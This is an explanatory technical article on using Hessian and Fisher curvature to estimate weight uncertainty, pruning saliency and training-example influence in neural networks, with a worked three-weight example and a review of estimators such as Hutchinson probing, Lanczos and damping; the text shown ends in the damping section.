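# Estimating weight uncertainty, weight importance and training-data influence in trained neural networks

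## Three questions about a trained network and the loss surface they share

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with a set of examples, measures the mismatch with a loss, and changes the weights a little at a time to reduce that loss. The resulting list of values is not very informative by itself, because a weight of 0.3 might be a value that the data determine to the second decimal or one of many that would have fitted equally well.

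Researchers ask three questions about a trained network. How uncertain is each weight, given that the data are finite? How much would the loss rise if a weight were removed? How much did a particular training example affect a particular output? The answers help researchers put error bars on weights and predictions, make networks smaller, and find the mislabelled examples behind a bad output. The standard answers to all three questions come from one matrix, which describes how the training loss curves around the trained weights.

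### The loss around the trained weights

The list of all weights is θ, and the total training loss is L(θ), the sum of the losses on all N training examples plus any penalty on large weights. The gradient ∇L is the list of slopes, where entry i is the rate at which the loss changes as weight i increases. Training ideally ends at a minimum, θ*, where every slope is zero, so distinguishing between directions there requires curvature. The Hessian, H, is the square table of second derivatives at θ*. Its diagonal entry Hii measures how sharply the loss bends when only weight i moves. The off-diagonal entry Hij measures coupling, which is how much moving weight i changes the slope along weight j.

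The second-order Taylor expansion puts these pieces together. For a small displacement δ away from θ*,

L(θ* + δ) ≈ L(θ*) + ∇L(θ*)ᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ.

At a minimum, the middle term is zero and the rise in loss is ½ δᵀHδ, a bowl centred on θ*. The standard estimators use this bowl in place of the actual loss. They assume that training reached a minimum, that the loss is close to quadratic over the relevant distance, and that H has an inverse. All three assumptions are doubtful for real networks. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, note that H can have negative eigenvalues when training stops early or the loss is not convex, which means that the loss curves downwards in some directions. Many methods therefore replace H with a related matrix, such as the Gauss-Newton matrix, that has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses.

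Papers also differ in whether they define H using the total loss or the average loss over examples. The averaged version is smaller by a factor of N, so formulas that use it need an extra 1/N in places. Using the total loss avoids this extra factor.

A network with three weights, all equal to 1, is enough to show how the estimates behave. Let its Hessian be

H = [[4, 1.9, 0], [1.9, 1, 0], [0, 0, 1]].

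Raising weight 1 by one unit increases the loss by 2. If weight 2 falls by two units at the same time, the loss increases by only 0.2, and if weight 2 rises by two units instead, the loss increases by 7.8. The loss surface therefore has a narrow valley in the plane of weights 1 and 2, where a change in one weight can largely offset a change in the other. The curvature is about 4.9 across the valley and about 0.08 along its floor. Weight 3 is not coupled to weight 1 or weight 2.

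### What exact answers would take

For uncertainty, the exact answer is the posterior, the probability distribution over weights given the data. Bayes' rule defines it as

p(θ | data) = p(data | θ) p(θ) / p(data).

Here p(θ) is the prior, which describes how plausible each setting of the weights θ was before training, and p(data | θ) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed labels given those weights. The denominator is the integral of the numerator over all possible settings. The uncertainty of a single weight is its spread under the posterior after integrating out all the other weights.

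No formula gives that integral for a neural network, so an exact treatment has to draw samples. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the reference method, proposes each new sample by simulating motion over the loss surface, with full passes through the data at every step. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) reports that one sample can take tens of thousands of epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set), and its experiments ran on hundreds of specialised processors. *Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reports that one such run, on the image classifier ResNet-20, took the equivalent of 60 million epochs to produce 240 samples. The method is inherently slow because each trajectory multiplies the number of forward and backward passes, whereas fitting a simpler approximate distribution needs one gradient update per batch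 of data, according to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025).

A direct way to measure how much a network depends on a weight is to set the weight to zero, evaluate the loss, restore the weight and repeat for the next one. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, called this "prohibitively laborious" when their own network had about 2,600 weights. A computer today would get through that network quickly, but a network with a billion weights still needs a billion evaluations over the training set. The procedure also measures only the effect of deleting a weight while the others stay fixed. If the others may adjust, the network has to be retrained separately for each deleted weight.

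For training examples, the exact quantity is the leave-one-out effect, which is the change in some measured output when one example is removed and the network is retrained. That output, called the query, might be the loss on a test image or the score of a sentence. Koh and Liang dismiss retraining for every example as too slow. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) came closest to doing it in *Datamodels*, which estimated the effect of each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the data, rather than removing one image at a time, and fitted a regression to predict each network's output from which images were in its training set. With other subset sizes and a second dataset, the total came to about four million networks. This was feasible because a single network took 17 seconds to train on one GPU.

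Randomness makes the leave-one-out effect even harder to measure. Two training runs on identical data end at different weights because their starting weights and the order of the examples differ. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that attributes much of the apparent error in leave-one-out comparisons to this randomness. The result of a single retraining per example may therefore depend more on the random seed than on the example, and averaging out the noise requires several retrainings per example.

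### What the Hessian gives instead

The bowl replaces all of this computation with entries of H and its inverse.

Take uncertainty first. The usual losses are negative log-probabilities, so a minimum of L is a peak of the posterior, with the penalty on large weights acting as the prior. MacKay, in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, expands the log posterior around that peak and obtains a Gaussian whose covariance matrix is the inverse Hessian. This is the Laplace approximation. It yields two different variances for each weight. The conditional variance, 1/Hii, is the spread of weight i while all the other weights stay fixed. The marginal variance, [H⁻¹]ii, is its spread when the others are free to move. (The textbook by Ting (2026), *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, derives both distributions for a general Gaussian.)

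In the three-weight network the conditional variances are 0.25, 1 and 1, while the marginal variances are about 2.56, 10.26 and 1. The data determine a combination of weights 1 and 2 but constrain each weight only loosely, so the diagonal of H understates the marginal variances of both by a factor of about ten. Using the diagonal alone would lead to the wrong conclusion that the data determine weight 1 best. For weight 3, which is not coupled to the others, the conditional and marginal variances are equal.

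Saliency, the estimated rise in loss when one weight is set to zero, comes in the same two versions. Le Cun and colleagues ignore coupling between weights and use ½Hii·wi², where wi is the weight's trained value. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, let the remaining weights readjust to their best values after the deletion, which gives wi²/(2[H⁻¹]ii).

| Weight | Conditional variance | Marginal variance | Saliency, others fixed | Saliency, others readjust |
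|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 2.56 | 2 | 0.195 |
| 2 | 1 | 10.26 | 0.5 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Weight 3 ranks joint last when the other weights stay fixed and first when they can readjust. If weight 1 is deleted, weight 2 can rise from 1 to 2.9 and compensate for most of the effect, so the loss increases by 0.195 instead of 2. No other weight can compensate for deleting weight 3. Each formula is correct for the operation it describes, so the choice between them depends on whether the remaining weights will be adjusted after the deletion. The example is not especially contrived, since Hassibi and Stork report that the Hessians were far from diagonal in all the problems they investigated.

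The table also shows how closely uncertainty and importance are related. The saliency with readjustment is half the square of the weight's distance from zero, where distance is measured in marginal standard deviations. Weight 2 is only about 0.3 standard deviations from zero, so removing it barely raises the loss once the other weights are readjusted.

For the effect of a training example, let g be the gradient of that example's loss at θ* and q the gradient of the query. Removing the example shifts the weights by approximately H⁻¹g, and the query changes by approximately

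qᵀH⁻¹g.

Koh and Liang, and Hong and colleagues, write this with the averaged Hessian and a factor of 1/N, which is equivalent. Suppose g = (0.1, 0, 0), so the example directly affects only weight 1, and q = (0, 1, 0), so the query depends only on weight 2. A diagonal version of H predicts that removing the example has no effect on the query, because it leaves out interactions between weights. The full matrix predicts that removal raises weight 1 by about 0.26 and lowers weight 2 by about 0.49, so the query changes by about −0.49.

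Retraining moves every weight, so the diagonal answer is in error here because it ignores the coupling between weights, and it can miss an effect entirely. The diagonal answer can be justified for saliency because a person can delete one weight and leave the others unchanged.

The three estimates rely on the quadratic assumption to different degrees. H grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples, N. In directions that the data determine well, the shift in the weights from removing one example therefore shrinks like 1/N, and the width of the posterior shrinks like 1/√N. Deleting a weight, however, moves it all the way to zero regardless of N. A quadratic that approximates the loss well enough for removing an example might therefore be inaccurate for deleting a large weight.

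The larger difficulty is computational. Accounting for coupling requires H⁻¹, and H has one entry for every pair of weights. The 2,600-weight network of Le Cun and colleagues already had a Hessian with 6.5 million entries, which they called enormous. A network with a billion weights has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, and inverting it takes computation that grows with the cube of the number of weights. Hong and colleagues note that the Hessians of modern networks are also often ill-conditioned, meaning that some directions are so much flatter than others that small errors in H become large errors in H⁻¹. Most of the research on all three questions is about computing useful quantities from H⁻¹ without forming the full matrix.

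### Where the three lines of work began

The work on training examples has the oldest roots. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied what is essentially the first derivative of a statistical estimator to judge how robust the estimator is to small changes in the data. Cook and Weisberg developed the idea for regression in the early 1980s, and Koh and Liang applied the resulting formula to neural networks in 2017. Using second derivatives to choose which weights to delete goes back to Le Cun and colleagues in 1989, who wanted a smaller network for reading handwritten zip codes. Hassibi and Stork accounted for the coupling between weights three years later. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, put error bars on the weights and outputs of a network. At least one early paper, Buntine and Weigend's *Bayesian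 Back-Propagation*, covers both weight pruning and weight uncertainty.

### Scoring influence estimates against retraining

The most direct test of an influence estimate compares it with the measured leave-one-out effect. The more common test today removes many examples at once. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced it as the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, and it works as follows:

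- Draw a number of random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, for example half of it.
- Retrain on each subset and record the query, preferably averaged over several random seeds.
- Predict the query for each subset by adding up the influence scores of the examples in it. (These scores describe an example's presence, so they have the opposite sign to the effect of removing it.)
- Compute the Spearman rank correlation between predictions and measurements across the subsets, then average over queries.

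A score of 1 means the method ranks the subsets perfectly, and a score near 0 means it ranks them no better than chance. Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough for a stable score.

Training noise pulls the score towards zero even when the method is good. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) calculate the size of this effect in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. Let λ be the variance due to training noise divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. With results averaged over R seeds, the noise divides the Pearson correlation by √(1 + λ/R), and the rank correlation shrinks in a similar way. For a small image network on CIFAR-10, they estimate a median λ of 3.43. With the usual five seeds, even a perfect method would then reach a correlation of only about 0.77 on a typical query. For the language model BERT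 on a question-answering dataset, λ is 0.19 and the maximum is about 0.98. An LDS of 0.5 is therefore a better result in the first setting than in the second, and raw scores from different datasets are hard to compare. The paper shows how to estimate the noise and correct for it, but most published scores are uncorrected.

Two further limits follow from the definition. Because predictions are sums over examples, the LDS does not measure how well a method captures interactions between examples. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026), one model that predicted the outcome for whole subsets reached a rank correlation of 0.738, while the sums of its individual scores reached only 0.386 on the same subsets. Rank correlation also does not depend on scale, so a method that overstated every effect tenfold would score the same as one that got the sizes right. This matters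 to anyone who wants to know how far an output would move and not just which examples moved it most.

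## The curvature matrices and how random probes estimate them

Papers on all three questions refer to "the Hessian" or "the Fisher", but they use these names for four different matrices, which can be equal but can also differ by a factor of a hundred. None of the four fits in memory for a large network, so most methods use estimates, many of which come from multiplying the matrix by random vectors.

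### Four matrices under two names

Take a network with one output, f, and a squared-error loss, so that each example contributes ½(f − y)² to the total. The chain rule splits the Hessian into two sums over the training examples:

H = Σ ∇f ∇fᵀ + Σ (f − y) ∇²f = G + R.

The first sum is the Gauss-Newton matrix, G. It contains only first derivatives of the output, as if the output were linear in the weights. The second sum, R, multiplies the bend in the output, ∇²f, by the residual f − y. For other losses G becomes Σ JᵀΛJ, where J holds the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights and Λ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. The usual losses are convex in the outputs, so G has no negative eigenvalues and any negative curvature in H comes from R. (A squared penalty on the weights would add a constant to the diagonal of H. These formulas omit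 it.)

The smaller R is, therefore, the better G works as a substitute for H. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) bounds the gap between G and H in terms of the residuals, and the gap is zero when the network fits every example perfectly. R also shrinks in the theoretical limit of very wide networks, because the output becomes nearly linear in the weights, but it is often unclear whether a given network is wide enough for this to apply.

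When a network's activations are piecewise linear, the blocks of H and G for any single layer are exactly equal, including their diagonals, wherever ∇²f exists. ReLU, which keeps positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero, is a common example of such an activation. If the other layers stay fixed, the output is piecewise linear in one layer's weights, so ∇²f is zero within that layer. ∇²f can still be nonzero between layers, because the output contains products of weights from different layers and a product has a nonzero mixed derivative. Any negative curvature in such a network must therefore involve several layers at once. This reasoning fails for layers that the network applies repeatedly, and for the query and key weights of a transformer, which act through a softmax.

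For each training input, the Fisher information, F, averages the outer product of the log-likelihood gradient over labels drawn from the model's own predictions. F equals G when the outputs are the natural parameters of an exponential-family distribution, as they are for squared error and softmax cross-entropy. In those cases, Λ is the same for every label and equals the average outer product of the gradients at the output. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) uses this equality to apply approximations developed for the Fisher to the Gauss-Newton matrix.

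The fourth matrix, the empirical Fisher, uses the labels in the dataset instead of labels drawn from the model. (Statisticians often use this name for the matrix that machine-learning papers call the Fisher, which adds to the confusion.)

| Matrix | Contribution of each training example | Labels | Negative eigenvalues possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian, H | Second derivatives of its loss | From the dataset | Yes |
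| Gauss-Newton, G | JᵀΛJ | Make no difference for the usual losses | No |
| Fisher, F | Average outer product of log-likelihood gradients | Drawn from the model | No |
| Empirical Fisher | Outer product of one log-likelihood gradient | From the dataset | No |

The change of labels can change the result substantially, as a network with a single weight w shows. Suppose the network predicts label 1 with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), and that p is 0.9. The second derivative of the loss is p(1 − p) = 0.09 per example, whatever the label. Because the output is linear in w, R is zero, and H, G and F all equal 0.09. The gradient, p − y, depends on the label. If every label in the dataset is 1, the empirical Fisher is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 per example, one ninth of F.

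If 90% of the labels are 1, the empirical Fisher is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, which is correct because the labels occur with the frequencies that the model predicts. If only half the labels are 1, the empirical Fisher rises to 0.41. It can therefore be too high or too low, and the error grows with the model's confidence: at p = 0.99 with every label 1, the true curvature is 0.0099 and the empirical Fisher is 0.0001. Using the empirical Fisher to estimate the variance of w would then overestimate that variance by a factor of about 100.

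Kunstner and colleagues make this argument more generally. The empirical Fisher approaches the Fisher at a minimum if the model can represent the true distribution of the labels and there is enough data relative to the model's capacity. Deep networks are flexible enough to make the first condition plausible, but the same flexibility lets them fit the training labels almost perfectly. Each example's gradient is then close to zero, and so is the empirical Fisher. High accuracy doesn't guarantee that the empirical Fisher will work either. In their logistic-regression examples, it failed for models that were at least 85% accurate and worked for one that was 73% accurate.

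*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) had already made this point before 2019, calling the empirical Fisher considerably less useful than the real Fisher as a curvature matrix. The empirical Fisher has stayed popular partly because people think the real one takes more computation. Kunstner and colleagues point out that replacing each dataset label with one label sampled from the model gives an unbiased estimate of the real Fisher with the same amount of computation.

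The Hessian also agrees with the Fisher when label frequencies match the model's predicted probabilities. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses this to estimate the sum of the Hessian's diagonal from squared gradient norms, without second derivatives, for models with about 100 million trainable weights. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely predictions match the data, and a close match is difficult to guarantee after fine-tuning on a small dataset.

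### Multiplying by the Hessian without forming it

Multiplying the Hessian H by a vector is much easier than writing out the whole matrix. If z is a fixed vector with one entry per weight, the inner product of the gradient ∇L with z is a single number, and the gradient of that number with respect to the weights is Hz. Software that computes gradients automatically can compute this second gradient as readily as the first. The calculation takes roughly two extra backward passes and needs to store only a few vectors the size of the network. A similar procedure works for G.

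The three-weight network from the previous section has H = [[4, 1.9, 0], [1.9, 1, 0], [0, 0, 1]]. If z = (1, 1, 1), the product Hz is (5.9, 2.9, 1), where each entry adds a diagonal entry of H to the others in its row. If z = (0, 1, 0), Hz is (1.9, 1, 0), the second column of H. Recovering the whole matrix this way takes n products for a network with n weights, one for each column.

An approximate version needs only ordinary gradients. Asante, Chang and Li (2026), in *Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models*, evaluate the gradient at θ + εz/2 and at θ − εz/2, subtract, and divide by ε. Ilin (2025), in *Hessian of Perplexity for Large Language Models by PyTorch autograd (Open Source)*, found that similar difference formulas based on loss values were sensitive to the step size ε, since a large step adds error from higher-order terms and a small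 one loses precision to rounding.

### Probing the trace and the diagonal

The trace of H is the sum of its diagonal entries, which is also the sum of its eigenvalues, so it measures total curvature. Hutchinson's estimator obtains it from random probes. Set each entry of z to +1 or −1 with equal probability, compute Hz, and take the inner product with z:

zᵀHz = Σi Hii zi² + Σi≠j Hij zi zj.

Every zi² equals 1, so the first sum is exactly the trace. The second sum is noise that averages to zero, because zi and zj are independent. Its variance is twice the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries of H. The three-weight Hessian has a trace of 6, which a single probe estimates as either 9.8 or 2.2. Averaging over m probes divides the variance by m. Probes with normally distributed entries also work, but then zi² varies, so the diagonal entries add noise too.

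To estimate the individual diagonal entries, multiply z and Hz entry by entry, written z⊙Hz, and leave out the final sum. Entry i is then

zi (Hz)i = Hii + Σj≠i Hij zi zj.

The products zi zj for j ≠ i have mean 0 and variance 1. They are also uncorrelated, because zi² = 1, so multiplying two different products zi zj and zi zk gives zj zk, which averages to zero. The variances therefore add, and the variance of the estimate from one probe is the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries in row i. Averaging over m probes divides this variance by m.

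The second row of the example has one nonzero off-diagonal entry, 1.9, so a single probe estimates the second diagonal entry as either 2.9 or −0.9, while its true value is 1. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 requires averaging 1.9²/0.1² = 361 probes. The third row has no nonzero off-diagonal entries, so one probe gives its diagonal entry exactly. This Hessian has no negative curvature in any direction, so the estimate of −0.9 has the wrong sign, and a method that needs a variance or a square root cannot use it.

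Random probing is wasteful for one weight, since the single product with (0, 1, 0) gives the exact answer. It helps when there are many weights, because each probe updates the estimates for all of them at once. A few hundred probes then take far less computation than one exact product for every weight.

*A Tight Analysis of Hutchinson's Diagonal Estimator* (Dharangutte and Musco, 2022) studies the error over the whole diagonal. The expected squared error, summed over all entries, is exactly the sum of all squared off-diagonal entries divided by m. The paper also proves that large deviations are unlikely, with a bound that does not contain the number of weights. These results are less useful for individual weights, because the off-diagonal sum can grow with the size of the network, and a small total error can still be large compared with entries close to zero.

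The same products can help estimate the error. The average of (Hz)i² over probes estimates the sum of all squared entries in row i, and subtracting the squared diagonal entry leaves the variance of a single-probe estimate. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) similarly reuses its products to estimate the trace of a squared matrix, and accumulates the sums in 32-bit precision even when the model runs at lower precision.

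### Curvature in real networks

Ilin applied the diagonal estimator to the first query matrix of OPT-125M, a small language model with about 125 million weights, using the WikiText-2 text dataset. The matrix is 768 by 768, so it has 589,824 weights. For comparison, Ilin computed the exact Hessian for the 768 weights in the first row, which gives 768 true diagonal entries. Exact Hessian blocks for several subsets of weights looked approximately diagonal. In a smaller test with 25 weights, about 60 of the 140 text sequences were enough for an accurate Hessian.

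However, Ilin differentiated perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. The Hessian of perplexity is the perplexity times the sum of the average loss's Hessian and the outer product of the loss gradient with itself. This outer product is zero only where the gradient is zero, which is unlikely on text the model was not trained on.

More importantly, random probes can give noisy estimates even when a matrix is approximately diagonal, because many small off-diagonal entries add up. Suppose every off-diagonal entry in a row were a thousandth of the diagonal entry. A picture of the matrix would show a clean diagonal line. But the row has 589,823 such entries, and their squares add up to 0.59 times the square of the diagonal entry, so an estimate from a single probe would have a standard error of 77%. Averaging about 59 probes would reduce it to 10%.

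The Hessian of a trained network typically has a few large eigenvalues and many close to zero, and some of the small ones are usually negative. Many are close to zero partly because each example adds to G a matrix whose rank is at most the number of outputs. If a network has more weights than examples times outputs, some eigenvalues of G must therefore be exactly zero. *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure* reports that the eigenvalues follow a power law in well-trained image networks and language models, with the k-th largest roughly proportional to k⁻ᵅ for some constant α.

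The Lanczos method finds the large eigenvalues of H from matrix-vector products. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by H, removes the part that lies along earlier vectors, and repeats. After m steps, this produces an m × m matrix whose nonzero entries lie on the diagonal and directly beside it. The eigenvalues of this small matrix approximate the extreme eigenvalues of H, often after a few dozen steps. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature extends the method to the whole spectrum. It treats each eigenvalue of the small matrix as a spike whose height is the squared first entry of its eigenvector, and averages the spikes over several random starting vectors. The result is an approximate histogram that shows how much of the spectrum lies near zero but cannot resolve the individual eigenvalues there.

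Because the data are also a sample, a precise curvature estimate from a few batches may be wrong for the full loss. *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) found the top three eigenvectors with Lanczos on 8 batches, then measured the curvature along them on 32 fresh batches. The median result was about 0.79 of the original value. Selection would be expected to cause this drop, because Lanczos finds the directions that curve most on the batches it is given, including any curvature due to noise.

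Separating out the directions with large eigenvalues can also make the diagonal estimator less noisy. *Stochastic diagonal estimation* (2022) proposes finding a low-rank part of the matrix first, computing the diagonal of that part exactly, and using random probes only for the remainder. In the three-weight example, the top eigenvector has an eigenvalue of about 4.92 and accounts for nearly all of the coupling between weights 1 and 2, so removing its contribution shrinks the off-diagonal entry from 1.9 to about −0.03. A single probe of the remainder then has a standard error of 0.03, whereas the plain estimator needed 361 probes to reach 0.1. Real networks will benefit less, because their coupling is spread over more directions.

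Asante and colleagues use the power law to bound the noise. The total variance of the diagonal estimates is at most the sum of the squared eigenvalues divided by the number of probes. If the k-th largest eigenvalue in absolute value is at most |λ₁|k⁻ᵅ, with α above ½, that sum converges, and the total variance with m probes is at most

λ₁² ζ(2α)/m,

where ζ is the Riemann zeta function. For α = 1, ζ(2) is about 1.64. The number of weights, n, does not appear, so adding weights does not increase the total noise as long as λ₁ and α stay the same.

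The bound measures noise relative to the largest eigenvalue, though, and a typical diagonal entry may be a tiny fraction of that. The paper's guarantee of a small error relative to the diagonal itself requires a number of probes that grows slightly faster than n. With 1,000 weights, α = 1 and a 10% error allowed with 95% confidence, the formula gives about 3.5 million probes, whereas 1,000 exact products would recover the entire matrix. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the estimator may do far better in practice. In the paper's compression experiments on Llama 2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, scores that included the estimated curvature did better than scores based on the gradient alone. This is evidence that noisy estimates can be useful for ranking, which doesn't require every entry to be accurate.

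### One trace for each layer

Many applications need a number for each layer rather than each weight, which makes the noise easier to manage. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh (2026), in *Stochastic Estimation of the Layer-wise Hessian Trace for Monitoring Neural-network Training*, estimate every layer's trace from one Hessian-vector product. They compute Hz for the whole network, split z and Hz by layer, and take a separate inner product for each layer. Coupling between layers averages out because the layers have independent random signs. Ten probes of a 50-layer network therefore require ten products instead of 500.

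They derive a variance formula for this estimate, which is the trace formula from above restricted to the layer's own block. But the formula only describes probing one layer alone. In the single-pass version, coupling to other layers also adds noise, but no bias. If weight 2 of the example were its own layer, its block would have no off-diagonal entries and the formula would give zero variance, yet the single pass would still return 2.9 or −0.9.

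They recommend 5 to 10 probes for monitoring a network during training. With batches of 128 images, the variation between batches was about a fifth to a tenth of the noise of a single-probe estimate, so further probes on the same batch bring little improvement. They also warn that when a network uses the same weights in several places, as with convolution filters, the software must add up the gradients from all the uses before it differentiates a second time. Treating the uses as separate weights drops the coupling between them and biases the trace by an unpredictable amount.

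They tested whether the layer traces could be used to detect when a network was memorising wrong labels, monitoring them in 300 training runs across three image-network architectures and two datasets. The method raised an alarm in 179 of 180 runs with corrupted labels and in 16 of 120 clean runs. It needed 20 clean runs of each architecture on each dataset for calibration, and the paper does not compare it with simpler signals such as validation loss. The result therefore shows that trace estimates carry usable information, but not that they are the best way to detect memorisation.

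*Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026) computes traces exactly for linear layers, without random probes, by multiplying second derivatives with respect to the layer's outputs by the squared norm of its inputs. This takes much less computation because a layer has far fewer outputs than weights.

### Estimating the diagonal of the Fisher

Estimates of the Fisher have a second source of randomness, the labels drawn from the model. Soen and Sun (2024), in *Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators*, compare two estimators that use these labels. One averages the squared gradients of the log-likelihood, and the other averages its negative second derivatives. Both are unbiased for networks with smooth activations, and both have a variance inversely proportional to the number of sampled labels.

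That variance grows with the fourth power of the output's slope with respect to the weight for squared gradients, and with the square of the output's curvature for second derivatives. The output of the one-weight logistic network is linear in the weight, so the second-derivative estimator returns exactly 0.09 for any label. The squared gradient is 0.01 with probability 0.9 and 0.81 with probability 0.1, which gives the right mean but a standard deviation of 0.24. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the true value would take about 711 sampled labels.

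Second derivatives take a lot of computation outside the last few layers, and the resulting estimate can be negative. Soen and Sun also restrict this estimator to smooth activations, which excludes ReLU. They argue that it is worth considering when accuracy matters more than speed, such as in a one-off analysis of a trained network. For most large networks, squared gradients remain the practical choice, and the remaining problem is reducing their noise.

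Sun (2025), in *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds*, does this for classifiers by applying Hutchinson's idea to the labels. The method covers every possible label at once instead of sampling one:

- For each example and each class, take the log-probability of that class.
- Multiply it by the square root of the class's predicted probability, treated as a constant, and by a random sign.
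- Add everything up, run one backward pass, and square each entry of the resulting gradient.

Squaring the sum produces the terms we want, each weighted by its probability, plus cross terms that average to zero. For a single input to the logistic network, the estimate is either 0.144 or 0.036. Its standard deviation is 0.054, compared with 0.24 when the estimate uses one sampled label.

Sun proves that the standard deviation of each estimated diagonal entry is at most √2 times the entry's true value. With sampled labels, this ratio has no upper limit. In the logistic example, it is 2.7 at a predicted probability of 0.9 and nearly 10 at 0.99. An error of √2 times the true value is still large, but averaging over many batches reduces it, and each batch needs only one backward pass. With ordinary sampled gradients, the software has to separate the examples in a batch before squaring.

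The experiments used 128 batches of 64 examples on six combinations of model and task, covering text, images and speech. The new estimate had an average relative error between 0.11 and 0.22. The empirical Fisher, which takes about as long to compute, had an average relative error between 0.17 and 56.8. It was accurate for two image networks with untrained final layers, but was off by a factor of more than 50 on average for one text model and one speech model. An underestimate of a positive number cannot have a relative error above 1, so those two failures must be severe overestimates. On the two tasks with fully fine-tuned models, a variant that keeps only the leading directions of the output curvature had even lower errors than the new estimate, 0.05 and 0.11, though it is always biased low.

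### Reusing the optimizer's squared gradients

Adam, the most common optimizer for large networks, stores something that resembles a Fisher diagonal. For each weight, it keeps a running average, v, of the squared gradient, which it uses to set the size of the next step. The paper that introduced Adam described v as an approximation to the diagonal of the Fisher. If that were accurate, training a network with Adam would also produce a curvature estimate with no extra computation.

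In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) examine how the two differ. Adam uses the labels in the dataset, so v is at best an estimate of the empirical Fisher and has the same problem as in the logistic example. Adam also averages the gradients over a batch before squaring, whereas the empirical Fisher squares each example's gradient and then averages. For two examples with gradients +1 and −1, squaring first gives 1 and averaging first gives 0. If the labels were drawn from the model, the order would change the expected result only by a constant factor, because the cross terms between examples would average to zero, but they need not do so with real labels.

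Adam's v also mixes gradients from many training steps, about the last 1,000 at the default setting, and some of these were computed at weights the network has since left. The scale differs too. Near a minimum, where gradients average roughly to zero, the diagonal of the empirical Fisher for the total loss is about N·B·v, where N is the number of training examples and B is the batch size. Further from a minimum, N·B·v overestimates the diagonal because the average gradient is larger.

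Li and colleagues tested v as a replacement for the Fisher in six settings, including merging several models into one, pruning, and learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. In nearly all of them, v performed about as well as the Fisher. It was slightly worse for pruning and better in one of the merging experiments, a difference they attributed to instability in the task. Computing the Fisher took between 2.5 seconds and about 14 hours, depending on the setting, while loading v took less than a second.

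Scale mattered only in the setting on learning new tasks, where the Fisher sets how strongly each weight resists change. On a sequence of image-classification tasks, accuracy was 76.0% with the Fisher, 75.3% with a rescaled v and 61.5% with v as Adam stores it. Shortening Adam's averaging window for v to about 20 steps lowered accuracy with the rescaled v to 72.8%.

These results are encouraging for ranking weights, but they are weak evidence about curvature. The "Fisher" in all of these comparisons is the empirical Fisher, so the experiments show only that one approximation can replace another. Five of the six settings also give the same answer if every entry is multiplied by the same constant, whereas a posterior variance depends on the scale of v, so any error in that scale changes the error bars. A practical obstacle is that developers who publish a model's weights rarely publish the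 optimizer's running averages.

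## Inverting the curvature matrix approximately

Marginal variances, saliencies with readjustment and influence scores all depend on the inverse of the curvature matrix, which is much harder to obtain than the matrix itself. The shortcut for multiplying a vector by H has no comparable version for H⁻¹.

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a common size in language models, has 16.8 million weights. Its curvature block has about 2.8×10¹⁴ entries, which would take up more than a petabyte at four bytes each, and inverting it would take around 5×10²¹ operations. K-FAC, a widely used method, approximates the block with two much smaller matrices that have 33.6 million entries in total, and inverting both takes around 10¹¹ operations.

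Most applications need only the product of H⁻¹ with a few vectors, which is easier to compute than H⁻¹ itself. In the influence score qᵀH⁻¹g, for example, H⁻¹q is the same for every training example, so it needs computing only once per query. The score is then its inner product with each example's gradient g. Finding the most influential examples still takes a backward pass over the whole training set. Methods for computing H⁻¹q either replace H with a matrix that is easy to invert or solve Hx = q iteratively.

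### Damping

Both approaches need an invertible matrix. Many eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton matrix G can be zero, so most methods add a damping constant λ to every diagonal entry and invert G + λI instead.

Damping is equivalent to penalising the weights for moving away from θ*. In the quadratic approximation to the loss around θ*, removing an example with gradient g moves the weights by the δ that minimises ½δᵀGδ − gᵀδ. Adding a penalty ½λ‖δ‖² changes the solution from G⁻¹g to (G + λI)⁻¹g. A damped influence score therefore estimates the effect of removing an example when the weights are kept near θ*, rather than when the network is retrained freely.

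The pull shrinks the answer most in directions of low curvature. Along an eigenvector with curvature σ, the damped inverse keeps a fraction σ/(σ + λ) of the undamped answer. The three-weight network from the first section has curvature of about 4.92 across its valley and 0.08 along the floor. In that section, removing one training example changed the query by −0.49, almost entirely because the weights moved along the floor.

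| Damping λ | Kept across the valley | Kept along the floor | Predicted change in the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | −0.49 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 44% | −0.21 |
| 1 | 83% | 7% | −0.03 |

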